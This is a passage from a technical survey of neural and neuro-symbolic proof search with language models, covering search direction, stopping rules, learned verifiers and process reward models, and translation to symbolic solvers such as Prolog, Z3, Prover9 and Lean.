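Some experiments come closer to isolating direction. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a backward reasoner called HBLR, which translates clear sentences into logic and leaves the rest in English. They compared it with a forward version that uses a chain-of-thought prompt and the same step for checking and correcting the reasoning. With GPT-4, the backward version answered 89.41% of ProofWriter questions correctly, compared with 81.24% for the forward version, and it led by an average of 5.69 percentage points across five datasets. This result favors backward reasoning, but it covers only the accuracy of the answers, not the proofs. In Kazemi and colleagues' experiment, the backward chain of thought did well on answers but badly on proofs.

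In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) changed only the prompt. They asked models to solve one- to three-step PrOntoQA problems by reasoning either forward or backward, then checked whether the written reasoning followed the requested order. In the table, the figures for order are percentages of the correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers (%): forward / backward | Followed the order (%): forward / backward |
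|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95.0 / 98.7 | 94.0 / 45.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.3 / 95.0 | 99.7 / 72.0 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 97.3 / 94.7 | 96.3 / 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 98.3 / 93.3 | 97.3 / 68.0 |

Accuracy differed little, but the models often failed to work backward when told to. GPT-4 did best with the backward prompt, yet fewer than half of its correct answers followed that order. Comparing prompts is therefore weak evidence about backward reasoning unless someone checks that the model actually worked backward. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, answered 97% correctly with either prompt and kept to the backward order in 96.7% of its correct answers. The problems were short, though, so neither direction could save much search.

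McGinness and Baumgartner also tried magic sets, a technique from database research that combines the two directions. A backward pass marks the rules and facts that could be relevant to the goal, and a forward pass then uses only those. For "Anne is quiet", the backward pass would keep R1, R2, R3 and the facts about Anne, and drop everything about Bob. The forward pass could then finish in three rule applications instead of six. On these short problems, magic sets did not improve on plain forward reasoning for any of the four models in the table.

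The model can also choose the search direction itself. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) trains a model to work backward as well as forward and to pick a strategy for each mathematics problem. It reports higher accuracy and shorter responses than with forward reasoning alone.

For someone building a prover today, the safer design choices are to let it backtrack from dead ends, store what it has already proved, and select a rule before selecting the facts for it. The choice of search direction then depends mostly on the theories. Backward chaining suits a large theory with a single goal, and forward chaining suits a small theory with many goals or a question that doesn't name the statement to prove.

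### Stopping rules

A search can end when it proves or disproves its goal. The harder decision is when to give up, and the systems make it in different ways:

| Stopping rule | Example | What "unknown" means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | SI | the rounds ran out |
| Learned stop signal | FaiRR | the model predicted that no further step was useful |
| Depth limit | LAMBADA | the search found no proof within that depth |
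| Halter with a step limit | Creswell and Shanahan's SI | no inference settled the question in time |
| Nothing new follows | iterative ProofWriter | the model found no further conclusion |

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, but someone has to choose the number. Five rounds left SI no room for error on five-step proofs. He and Roy allowed SI ten rounds because they found it rarely derived anything new after that, but it still had the lowest average in their GPT-4o comparison.

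A learned stopping signal adapts to the problem, but it can end the search too soon. Early stops caused 80% of FaiRR's sampled errors and, according to Sanyal and colleagues, 50% of iterative ProofWriter's. On deeper problems, FaiRR missed about 5% of the inferences the proofs needed. An early stop does more damage than a poor selection because the system has no later round in which to recover.

LAMBADA's depth limit restricts the length of each chain of rules but not the number of branches. If every module worked perfectly, "unknown" at depth 3 would mean that no proof of depth 3 or less exists. A limit on the total number of steps wouldn't guarantee this, because the search may have used them all in the wrong part of the tree. Unlike test sets, real problems don't come with a known maximum depth, so a user could raise the limit gradually and keep the subgoals that the cache already lists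 as proved.

### The two-stage halter

Creswell and Shanahan split the halter into two stages. After each round, the halter receives the question and the latest inference and predicts whether the inference is enough to answer the question. If not, SI runs another round. If so, the halter receives the inference again, with the possible answers but without the question, and picks the closest match. If SI reaches the step limit without such an inference, the system answers "unknown". For ProofWriter, they merged the two stages into one prediction of "true", "false" or "unknown".

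The researchers trained the halter on reference proofs, using each intermediate inference as an example of "no, continue" and each final one as an example of "yes, stop". When they gave it complete reference proofs, it answered almost perfectly on ProofWriter and 88.8% correctly on EntailmentBank. Some of the system's errors on EntailmentBank's science questions therefore come from the halter even when the proof is right.

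Allowing the answer "unknown" made the remaining answers more reliable, which is useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. When Creswell and Shanahan excluded the unanswered problems, accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth of ProofWriter. On EntailmentBank, it was 87.5% with only the needed premises and 83.7% with distractors.

However, the halter's "unknown" doesn't show that no proof exists, because the halter receives one inference at a time and never the whole theory. In Creswell and Shanahan's main test, every goal had a proof, because they had removed the ProofWriter goals whose correct verdict was "unknown", which have no proof to train on. An "unknown" in that test therefore always meant that the system had failed to find an existing proof in time.

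### What an exhausted search proves

A search must exhaust every possibility to establish that a goal has no proof. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this stopping rule in a prompt that tells a model to apply rules until it derives the goal or no rule gives anything new, and to answer "unprovable" in the second case.

Both search directions can end without proving "Bob is kind". The forward search ends with eight facts, none of which is the goal, and the backward search stops at R5 because nothing establishes that Bob is blue. Under the open-world assumption, the search must also fail to prove "Bob is not kind" before the verdict can be "unknown".

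If a rule selector overlooks one matching rule, a provable goal can be labeled "unknown", and nothing in the output will look wrong. LAMBADA's errors fit this pattern. Its "proved" and "disproved" answers were mostly right, but it answered "unknown" for a number of goals that had proofs. Iterative ProofWriter's "None" output is also a model's prediction, in this case that nothing else follows.

Even a perfect search can find only proofs that use the kinds of inference the system can make. LAMBADA applies rules from condition to conclusion and can't argue by contradiction. Suppose the theory also said that Carl is not young. Since kind people are young, Carl can't be kind. But no rule in the theory ends in "not kind", and the only one that ends in "kind" requires Carl to be blue. LAMBADA would therefore answer "unknown" to the goal "Carl is not kind", even though it follows from the theory.

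LogicTree answers "unknown" both when it has explored every tree and when it reaches its limit of 80 steps. A system should label these outcomes differently, because only the first is evidence that no proof exists.

A forward search has an advantage here because a conventional program can check its final list. If the theory contains no negation, the program only has to confirm that the list includes every given fact and that no rule adds anything to it. The list then describes a world in which every premise holds and "Bob is kind" is false, so no valid proof of that goal can exist, whatever mistakes the language model made. Rules written in free English must first be translated into a form the program can apply.

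## Searching for proofs with a verifier

A prover can go wrong whether or not it is given the goal, but one that is given the goal tends to generate unsupported steps that lead to it. Yang and colleagues give an example from EntailmentBank in which the goal is "The next new moon will occur on June 30". The premises state only that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. EntailmentWriter, which is given the goal, concluded that the next new moon would come 28 days after June 2, although that date is not in the premises.

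A prover that isn't given the goal draws true conclusions that don't help prove it. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, measured this with SCSearch, a system that combines two statements at a time. One model writes the conclusions without being given the goal, and a separate model scores pairs of statements to select which to try next. On EntailmentBank with distractors, the search reached 7.9% of the provable goals within 20 steps when the scoring model wasn't given the goal either, and 47.4% when it was.

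SCSearch therefore uses the goal only to select premises, as SI does. Yang and colleagues' NLProofS also gives the goal to the model that writes the steps, and relies on a verifier to catch steps that don't follow from their premises.

### The prover and the verifier

The prover is a fine-tuned T5 model that takes the goal, the theory and the proof so far as input and generates the next step. To make training examples, Yang and colleagues took a reference proof and picked one step as the target. The partial proof in the input contained everything the target depends on and nothing that depends on it. Steps from unrelated branches were included at random, so the prover learned to continue a proof whatever the order of its branches. When generating a proof, the prover proposes several steps at once, and a program discards any that are malformed or cite a statement not yet derived.

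The verifier is a separate model, a fine-tuned version of the text classifier RoBERTa. It takes the premises and conclusion of a single step and returns a score from 0 to 1. Its input doesn't include the goal, so it can't score a conclusion higher for reaching the goal.

Training a verifier takes invalid steps as well as valid ones, but reference proofs contain only valid ones. Yang and colleagues made the invalid ones automatically by altering valid steps. Starting from the step that derives "Anne is young" from R1 (kind people are young) and F1 (Anne is kind), their method would give examples like these:

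| Alteration | Resulting step | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a premise | R1 → Anne is young | both datasets |
| Swap a premise for a distractor with similar words | R1, F2 → Anne is young | both datasets |
| Negate the conclusion | R1, F1 → Anne is not young | RuleTaker |
| Copy a premise as the conclusion | R1, F1 → Anne is kind | EntailmentBank |

The copied premise follows from the selection, so this step is valid but useless. Yang and colleagues included such steps because models often copy a premise when they can't find a conclusion. Some of the other alterations may produce acceptable steps by accident. If the missing premise is common knowledge, such as the fact that the sun is a star, a person would still draw the conclusion without it, so the verifier learns to reject a reasonable step.

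### The proof graph

NLProofS keeps everything it has found in a proof graph, which holds the given premises, the derived statements and the goal. For each derived statement, the graph stores only the best step found so far. Given premises score 1. A statement u that a step s derives from premises v₁, …, vₗ scores

```
score(u) = min( score(s), score(v₁), …, score(vₗ) )
```

The step's own score is the average of the verifier's score and the probability the prover assigned to the step. The verifier checks whether the step is valid. The prover receives the goal as input, so its probability also reflects whether the step is likely to be part of a proof. The score of the whole proof is the score of the goal.

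The search then runs as follows:

1. Build a first proof by letting the prover write one step after another without looking back.
2. Pick part of the graph at random as a partial proof.
3. Ask the prover for several next steps and score them.
4. Add any new statements. If a step gives an existing statement a higher score, replace its old step and update everything that depends on it.
5. Repeat from 2 until a round changes nothing, then return the best proof of the goal.

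Suppose the first proof derives "Anne is young" from R2 (rough people are young), and that step scores 0.80. The last step, which concludes that Anne is quiet, scores 0.90. In the next round, the prover proposes R1 instead, and that step scores 0.95:

```
                       first proof     after the new step
Anne is young          0.80 (by R2)    0.95 (by R1)
last step              0.90            0.90
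Anne is quiet          0.80            0.90
```

The proof's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the last step is now its weakest, so finding an even better way to derive "Anne is young" would not raise the score further.

Circular proofs can't enter the graph because a conclusion never scores higher than the premises it rests on. A step that derives "Anne is young" from one of its own consequences can't improve that statement's score, so the search doesn't add the step to the graph. However, the search can stop too early. It ends after the first round without an improvement, even if a different partial proof would have led to one.

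### Minimum or product

Another method is to multiply the step scores. Proof A would then score 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and proof B 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so both methods rank proof A higher. The rankings can differ when proofs have different lengths. A proof with ten steps that each score 0.90 has a minimum of 0.90 but a product of only 0.35, so it would rank above a one-step proof scoring 0.85 under the minimum and below it under the product.

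If each score were the probability that a step is valid, and errors were independent, the product of the scores would be the probability that the whole proof is valid. Bostrom and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that about 58% of SCSearch's proofs contain no error, given that human annotators judged 82% of its steps valid. For a single-shot model with 65% valid steps, the estimate is 35%. A high minimum step score therefore doesn't guarantee that a long proof is sound.

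Multiplying scores up the tree also has a flaw, because it counts a derived statement's risk twice if two branches of the proof use that statement, while taking the minimum counts it once. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as one simple choice and did not test others. Using the minimum didn't lead to excessively long proofs. NLProofS averaged 2.9 steps on EntailmentBank's validation problems, compared with 3.2 in the reference proofs.

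The product makes more sense when the premises are uncertain too. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a backward-chaining system that writes its own premises instead of taking them from a theory. The same model then scores how likely each premise is to be true and whether the step is valid, and the system multiplies these scores. It also scores every statement directly, without a proof, and keeps a proof only if the proof's score is higher. For example, the model scored "a suit of armor conducts electricity" as uncertain, but gave high scores to "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". Each extra premise lowers the product, so a longer proof needs higher-scoring premises to reach the same score.

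The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the average step score as an alternative to the minimum. The average is a poor choice for proofs, because nine steps scored at 0.99 and one at 0.10 still average 0.90.

### What the search added

On EntailmentBank with distractors, NLProofS produced exactly the annotators' proof for 33.3% of the goals, compared with 27.7% for MetGen, the previous best system of similar size. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, gave that system modules for three types of inference, each in a forward and a backward version. Given "Anne is young" and R1, for example, a backward module should write "Anne is kind". A controller scores the possible steps and the states they lead to, and keeps the ten best states. In a version of MetGen about five times as large, replacing the controller with a measure of sentence similarity reduced the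 share of exact proofs from 28.0% to 3.2%, while removing the backward modules reduced it only to 27.0%.

Part of NLProofS's lead may come from the scoring. MetGen's steps always have two premises, so even an equally good proof from MetGen can't match the 26% of reference proofs that contain a step with more than two. On the other hand, MetGen had extra training data from Wikipedia. When systems had to retrieve their own premises, MetGen did slightly better than NLProofS (8.6% against 6.9%).

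Yang and colleagues removed parts of NLProofS to see what each contributed. The RuleTaker figures below are for open-world problems up to depth 3, and all figures are percentages:

| Version | EntailmentBank, exact proofs | RuleTaker, correct proofs | RuleTaker, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Search with the verifier's score only | 29.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
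| Search with the prover's score only | 31.9 | 91.4 | 67.0 |
| Stepwise prover, no search | 31.8 | 84.2 | 64.3 |
| Single-shot prover, no search | 27.1 | 72.7 | 54.8 |

On EntailmentBank, search adds only 1.5 points to NLProofS's score, about as much as results varied between training runs. Most of its lead over EntailmentWriter, which scored 20.9% with a model of the same size, comes from a better implementation (6.2 points) and from writing proofs one step at a time (4.7 points). Search guided by the verifier alone did worse than no search. Valid steps aren't always useful, and without the prover's score, little in the search favors the useful ones.

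Exact matching may understate the benefit of search, though. When the researchers judged 100 steps from each system by hand, they found that 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, compared with 65% for the stepwise prover and 77% for the full system. Search therefore improved the validity of steps more than their agreement with the annotators.

On RuleTaker, the verifier made a large difference because some goals have no proof. NLProofS tries to prove both the goal and its negation, and a simple classifier chooses the verdict from the two proof scores. This works only if bad proofs get low scores, but a prover trained only on valid steps can score a proof of a false statement just as highly. Every goal in EntailmentBank is provable, so there the scores only need to rank proofs of a true statement. Even with the verifier, NLProofS did no better on RuleTaker than iterative ProofWriter,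 which got 99.7% of the proofs right on the same problems without access to the goal. Withholding the goal therefore barely reduces accuracy when the sentences come from templates.

### Which module holds it back

To find the bottleneck, Yang and colleagues gave each module access to the reference proofs. The "oracle" prover added every reference step whose premises were available to its own proposals, and the "oracle" verifier gave every reference step a score of 1. These are the percentages of exact proofs on EntailmentBank's validation problems with distractors:

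| Version | Exact proofs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prover and verifier | 37.1 |
| Oracle verifier | 37.9 |
| Oracle prover | 66.3 |
| Both | 75.2 |

A perfect supply of steps added 29.2 points, while improving the verifier alone added 0.8. The verifier can only choose among the steps it receives, and the right one was usually missing. Once the prover supplied it, improving the verifier added another 8.9 points. Even that gain probably understates what a perfect verifier could do, because the oracle used to improve the verifier raised the scores of reference steps but didn't lower those of invalid ones.

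Yang and colleagues conclude that a prover needs variety more than precision, since the verifier can filter out bad proposals. Some of their own prover's proposals were redundant, such as the same step with its premises in a different order.

### A value function that also judges usefulness

Creswell and Shanahan added search to SI. Their scoring model, which they call a value function, takes the theory, the question and the trace so far as input and outputs the probability that the latest step is "correct". A step counts as correct only if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest reference proof, so deriving "Anne is young" from R2 is incorrect if the reference proof uses R1.

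The negative examples come from replacing one premise in a reference selection with a random statement from the theory and letting the inference module draw a conclusion. If R4 (kind people are green) replaces R1, the module receives R4 and F1 and writes "Anne is green". That conclusion is valid but irrelevant, and it counts as incorrect. The value function therefore learns to penalize irrelevant steps as well as invalid ones. However, a low score doesn't show whether a step is invalid or irrelevant. A prompt in *PRISM* (2026) distinguishes the two by marking a step −1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right but doesn't advance the solution, and +1 if it does.

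The value function guides a beam search, which follows several traces at once. SI generates P possible next steps for each of B traces, the value function scores all B × P results, and the search keeps the best B, repeating until every trace has halted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without this search. The whole-proof model is the hybrid described earlier, which has the goal in its input when it generates the proof and uses the halter to produce the answer.

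| Problems | SI: without / with search | Whole-proof model: without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 1 | 98.3 / 99.4 | 97.0 / 98.7 |
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 38.4 / 63.4 | 44.6 / 56.8 |
| EntailmentBank, needed premises only | 72.4 / 83.2 | 78.5 / 82.9 |
| EntailmentBank, with distractors | 55.9 / 72.9 | 60.3 / 76.2 |

Search helps most on deep problems and problems with distractors, where a single bad selection is most likely to ruin the trace. The value function also transferred to another kind of text. One trained on EntailmentBank's science facts raised SI's depth-5 accuracy on ProofWriter to 61.7%, almost as high as with one trained on ProofWriter itself.

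With distractors, the whole-proof model got more answers right than SI, but search made its proofs less trustworthy by increasing how often they included invented premises. The value function's negative training examples used only real statements from the theory, so it wasn't trained to reject invented ones, which may explain why it didn't prevent this.

### How search exploits a verifier's mistakes

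A search selects for high scores, so it can pick an invalid step that the verifier overrates. Suppose the prover proposes "Anne is quiet" directly from R4 and F1, and the step scores 0.92. The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises, but the step's score beats the sound proof's 0.90, so it replaces that proof. NLProofS never lowers a statement's score, so further search can't undo the mistake unless it finds a proof with a higher score.

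The more candidates a search generates, the more likely the verifier is to accept an invalid step. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of invalid steps and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one of 10 invalid candidates and an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 100. A prover that sees the goal makes this worse because many of its invalid steps lead straight to the goal, so accepting just one of them completes a false proof. NLProofS's search still raised the measured share of valid steps from 65% to 77%, so it removed more bad steps than it introduced. A much larger search with the same verifier might not.

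Creswell and Shanahan published the traces that their value function rated highest, and some of them are flawed. In one example, the question is why fanning a wood fire makes it burn hotter. A single step from two given facts about oxygen would answer it, but SI took five steps, repeated itself, reasoned in a circle and chose the wrong answer. The value function still gave the final trace about a 98% probability of being correct. It also tolerated repeated steps on ProofWriter, which the researchers attribute to repetition in the reference proofs it was trained on.

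Entailer sometimes uses a premise that nearly repeats the statement to be proved. In an analysis of 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the same model answered correctly without a proof, this happened in 20% of cases. The verifier will probably accept such a step because a statement follows from itself, but the proof then adds nothing to the model's original guess. NLProofS trains its verifier to reject exact copies, but it might still accept a paraphrase.

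A search can also stop at the wrong statement. SCSearch uses another model to decide whether a conclusion matches the goal. That model accepted "Lichens and soil are similar to being produced by breaking down rocks" as proof that lichens can form soil by breaking down rocks. Bostrom and colleagues set a strict threshold for accepting a match. At that threshold, 95.8% of the matches the model accepted were correct, but it missed about a third of the true matches.

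### Training verifiers on real errors

A verifier is most likely to miss errors unlike those in its training data, so it matters where its negative examples come from. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, criticize altered steps like those used for NLProofS as artificial and unnatural. (PRM stands for process reward model, the usual name today for a verifier that scores individual steps.) Newer methods let a language model make its own mistakes and then find a reliable way to label them:

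| Verifier | Source of invalid steps | How they get their labels |
|---|---|---|
| NLProofS | altered reference steps | assumed invalid |
| Value function for SI | conclusions from a selection with one premise replaced | assumed incorrect |
| Entailer | its own proofs of wrong answers | crowdworkers |
| FoVer | a model's attempts at formal problems | a solver or proof assistant |
| LeanPRM | a model's attempts at mathematical proofs | a proof assistant and a second model |

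In FoVer, Kamoi and colleagues had two small language models solve logic problems from FLD×2 in formal notation and used Z3, an automated solver, to check each step separately. A step is valid if its premises and the negation of its conclusion can't all be true together. These checks gave them 20,000 labeled steps, and formal proofs of mathematical word problems gave another 20,000.

They then tested whether the trained verifiers could judge reasoning in ordinary English. A model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of logic problems, before and after the training:

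| Verifier | FOLIO | LogicNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 → 60.1 | 39.2 → 41.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0 → 63.5 | 44.4 → 49.6 |

The average gain of about two points was not statistically significant for either model. The verifiers improved much more at telling good steps from bad in mathematics. Their score on a standard measure of this, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose by about ten points. Better judgment of steps therefore doesn't guarantee a much better choice among seven finished solutions, perhaps because all of them can be wrong.

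*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to harder proofs. A Claude model wrote each step of a mathematical proof twice, once in English and once for the proof assistant Lean, without feedback from Lean. Lean then found the first formal step that failed, and a second model removed cases where only the syntax was at fault. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labeled steps. A small model, Qwen3-4B, labeled every step correctly in 48.2% of test proofs before training on this data and 74.7% afterward. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels, reached 60.3%.

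The researchers also had the verifiers choose among several proofs of olympiad-level problems. As the number of proofs grew, the choices improved with LeanPRM training but stayed close to chance with PRM800K training.

Lean's labels are sometimes wrong when transferred to English, because a step can be correct in English but fail in Lean, and the second model doesn't always catch this. In an audit of 60 steps labeled with the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 26 to be sound. Four commercial models, prompted to do the same job as the verifier, labeled between 71.7% and 80.3% of the test proofs perfectly. All four got the same 26 of the 200 proofs wrong, and some of the test labels for those proofs may well be mistaken. On a separate benchmark of olympiad proofs, the commercial models scored at least 80.7%, against 66.4% for the small verifier. For someone who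 can afford the calls, prompting a strong general model is now a serious alternative to training a verifier.

*VeryTrace* (2026) takes that approach. For each deduction, an auditing model receives the premises, the name of the rule and the conclusion, and judges only whether the conclusion follows. The trace passes only if every step passes, which again amounts to taking the minimum of the step scores, here 0 or 1. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) labels each step verified, flawed or open. A step is open if it relies on a fact for which the verifying agent can give neither a proof nor a precise source.

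Checking each step separately can miss gaps between steps, so *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a theorem prover to test each step and then whether the valid steps together settle the goal. Reference proofs also need checking, because verifiers learn from them what a valid step looks like. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) uses the language model o3-mini to translate human-written derivations into logic, then checks each step with Z3. According to the paper, an invalid step would pass if the translator corrected a faulty claim without flagging it.

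## Giving inference steps to a symbolic solver

A symbolic solver is a conventional program that derives formulas from other formulas by fixed rules of logic, so it can't produce an invalid step, whereas a learned verifier can give one a high score. The solver works only on formulas, so a language model first has to translate the sentences. Every step of the solver's proof is then correct relative to the translation, but the proof holds for the original theory only if the formulas mean the same as the sentences.

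### A perfect proof of the wrong theory

In Prolog notation, the theory about Anne and Bob becomes:

```
F1  kind(anne).
F2  rough(anne).
F3  rough(bob).
R1  young(X) :- kind(X).
R2  young(X) :- rough(X).
R3  quiet(X) :- young(X), rough(X).
R4  green(X) :- kind(X).
R5  kind(X)  :- blue(X).
```

From these lines, a solver can find both proofs of `quiet(anne)`. Now suppose the model misreads R3 as "Young or rough people are quiet". Prolog expresses "or" with two rules:

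```
R3a  quiet(X) :- young(X).
R3b  quiet(X) :- rough(X).
```

The solver can now prove that Anne is quiet in one step, from F2 and R3b. The verdict is still right, so a test that scores only verdicts would miss the error. It matters only for someone who is young but not rough. If the theory also contains the fact that Dana is kind, the solver finds this proof:

```
kind(dana)     given
young(dana)    by R1
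quiet(dana)    by R3a
```

Both inferences are valid, and any proof checker would accept them. But the English theory doesn't imply that Dana is quiet, and the right verdict is "unknown".

Other mistranslations make a theory weaker. If F2 were translated as `rugged(anne)` while R3 still required `rough(X)`, both proofs of "Anne is quiet" would fail. The solver would correctly report that its formulas neither prove nor disprove the goal.

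### Translating everything first

Two systems from 2023 translate the whole problem and then run a solver once. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matches the solver to the type of problem. It sends rule problems such as ProofWriter's to a logic programming engine, ordering puzzles to a constraint solver, law school admission questions to Z3, and problems in full first-order logic to the theorem prover Prover9.

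Unlike LAMBADA, Prover9 can argue by contradiction, so it could prove that Carl is not kind from the fact that he is not young.

These are the results with GPT-4, in percent:

| Test set | Translations that ran | Correct answers: chain of thought | Correct answers: Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 100.0 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
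| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 79.9 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 32.6 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

Whenever a translation failed to run, Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought, so about two thirds of its AR-LSAT answers were produced without a solver. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but a sixth of the answers were still wrong. The solver is deterministic, so the likely cause is formulas that were grammatical but had the wrong meaning.

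Pan and colleagues tried to repair translations by sending the solver's error messages back to the model. On FOLIO, this raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify a malformed formula, but not an "or" that should have been "and". In one published error, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" but still produced a grammatical constraint.

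*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into formulas ten times, runs Prover9 on every version and takes the most common verdict. With GPT-4, 98.3% of the verdicts on ProofWriter were correct. Accuracy was about the same at every proof depth, while chain of thought became less accurate as proofs grew deeper. The improvement came from the solver, since the model did no better than when answering directly if it wrote the same kind of formulas but drew the conclusion itself.

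On FOLIO, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought 75.3%, a difference within the range of chance. Olausson and colleagues found three kinds of error in LINC's translations:

- *Missing common knowledge.* The theory states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formulas never state that Harry is a person, so the rule doesn't apply to him.
- *Badly chosen symbols.* The model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, and the solver could no longer conclude that the man was German.
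- *Broken syntax.* This affected 13% of GPT-4's translations. The most common fault was using one symbol with different numbers of arguments.

The first two kinds remove information, so they mostly produce false "unknown" verdicts. LINC answered "uncertain" on 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When it did answer "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for chain of thought.

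Li and colleagues, who built the backward reasoner HBLR, later ran a similar test with GPT-4. On the three synthetic datasets, between 83% and 96% of the answers were right, compared with 74% on FOLIO and 43% on AR-LSAT. They call these figures translation accuracy, although a right answer can come from a bad translation, as it did for Anne. To avoid bad translations, HBLR leaves unclear sentences in English, and a second model call replaces doubtful formulas with the original sentences. A solver can't work with this mixture of formulas and English, so a language model has to draw the conclusions, which removes the guarantee that each inference is valid.

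### Translating only what the search needs

Lee and Hwang (2024), in *SymBa*, put the solver in charge of a backward search that starts with an empty set of formulas. Whenever the solver can't prove a subgoal, it calls the model, which looks through the English theory for a fact or rule that might help and translates it. The search for "Anne is quiet" could go like this:

```
Solver is stuck on    Model supplies
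quiet(anne)           quiet(X) :- young(X), rough(X).    (R3)
young(anne)           young(X) :- kind(X).               (R1)
kind(anne)            kind(anne).                        (F1)
rough(anne)           rough(anne).                       (F2)
```

The model might also return R2 and R5, which fit two of these subgoals, but R4 and F3 need no translation. Before a formula enters the search, a program rejects it if its syntax is invalid or it doesn't unify with the current subgoal. The misread R3 would still pass, because both `quiet(X) :- young(X)` and `quiet(X) :- rough(X)` match `quiet(anne)`.

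Lee and Hwang compared SymBa with their own reproduction of LAMBADA, using GPT-4 Turbo for both. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on 300 ProofWriter problems:

| Goals | Number | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof contains a negation | 97 | 4.7 | 72.2 |
| Proof contains no negation | 76 | 73.2 | 59.6 |
| No proof exists | 127 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| All | 300 | 69.7 | 79.8 |

The figures in LAMBADA's column are inconsistent. The first three imply an overall score of 61.6%, so either the total is wrong or the score on proofs with negation should be about 30%. In either case, SymBa leads overall only because of its score on proofs with negation, since it did worse than LAMBADA on proofs without negation.

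The solver also checks that a variable shared by several conditions has the same value in each. Suppose Charlie is cold if someone is both young and round. LAMBADA can prove "someone is young" with Alan and "someone is round" with Bob, without checking that both conditions hold for the same person. When Lee and Hwang switched off this check in SymBa, accuracy on ProofWriter barely changed (80.5%), but on the family relations in CLUTRR it fell from 84.3% to 68.3%. They also examined 30 CLUTRR proofs with correct answers from each system. All of SymBa's were sound, compared with 13% of LAMBADA's.

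SymBa was also much cheaper and faster than LAMBADA. It solved the 300 ProofWriter problems with 0.88 million tokens, at a cost of $27 and in 1.15 hours, compared with 6.63 million tokens, $222 and 24 hours for LAMBADA. LAMBADA calls a language model to break down goals and match rules, while SymBa's solver does both with very little computation.

### Other ways to divide the work

A language model can also guide a solver without being able to affect its conclusions. In work on syllogisms, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues used one model to pick premises and another to suggest a statement for a proof by contradiction. A symbolic prover first searches with the chosen premises, and if that fails, it starts again with the whole theory. A bad suggestion therefore only slows the search. With good models, a typical proof took about 250 search steps, down from about 500,000.

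All the goals in that experiment were provable. For an unprovable goal, the restricted search saves no work, because it must fail and the full search must still run. The guarantee also requires the system to discard any premise that isn't in the theory. This matters because most of the models' wrong selections contained invented premises, and a prover would use those as readily as real ones.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, apply a solver to selected steps of informal mathematics. A reasoning model writes in English and sends its critical steps to a tool, which handles each one as follows:

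1. A translator writes the step as a statement in the proof assistant Lean, which must compile.
2. A model translates the statement back into English, and the reasoning model judges whether it matches the original.
3. A prover, itself a language model that writes Lean proofs, attempts both the statement and its negation.
4. The tool reports that the step is proved, disproved or undecided, and the reasoning model continues from there.

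With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a high school mathematics competition, from 50% to 70%. Translation was a bottleneck. On a harder test set, with one attempt at each translation, giving the prover 16 attempts instead of one raised accuracy from 15.6% to just 16.6%. With four attempts at each, accuracy was 30.3%.

HERMES also stores proved steps and supplies them as assumptions for later ones. This keeps a long argument coherent, but an undetected error can carry over into later steps.

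*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) removes the solver. The model writes a plan and a Prolog program, writes out the search that Prolog would perform, and then gives an answer. The model can therefore take questions such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", where the needed facts aren't stated and "good" has no exact definition. However, no program checks any step before the model answers.

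Arakelyan and colleagues used real Prolog afterward to check how closely the simulated searches matched real ones. On average, 67% of the programs ran, but executing them gave the right answer only 47% of the time. Answers tended to be more accurate when the simulated and real searches matched more closely.

FLARE scored 98.9% on PrOntoQA with GPT-4o, against 83.2% for Logic-LM. However, the Logic-LM figure is the same as the one Pan and colleagues published for the original GPT-4 in 2023, so the newer model may explain part of the gap. On AR-LSAT, FLARE scored 39.8%, below Logic-LM's 43.0%.

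The systems leave different things for the user to take on trust:

| System | What a program checks | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, LINC | every inference | the translation of the whole problem |
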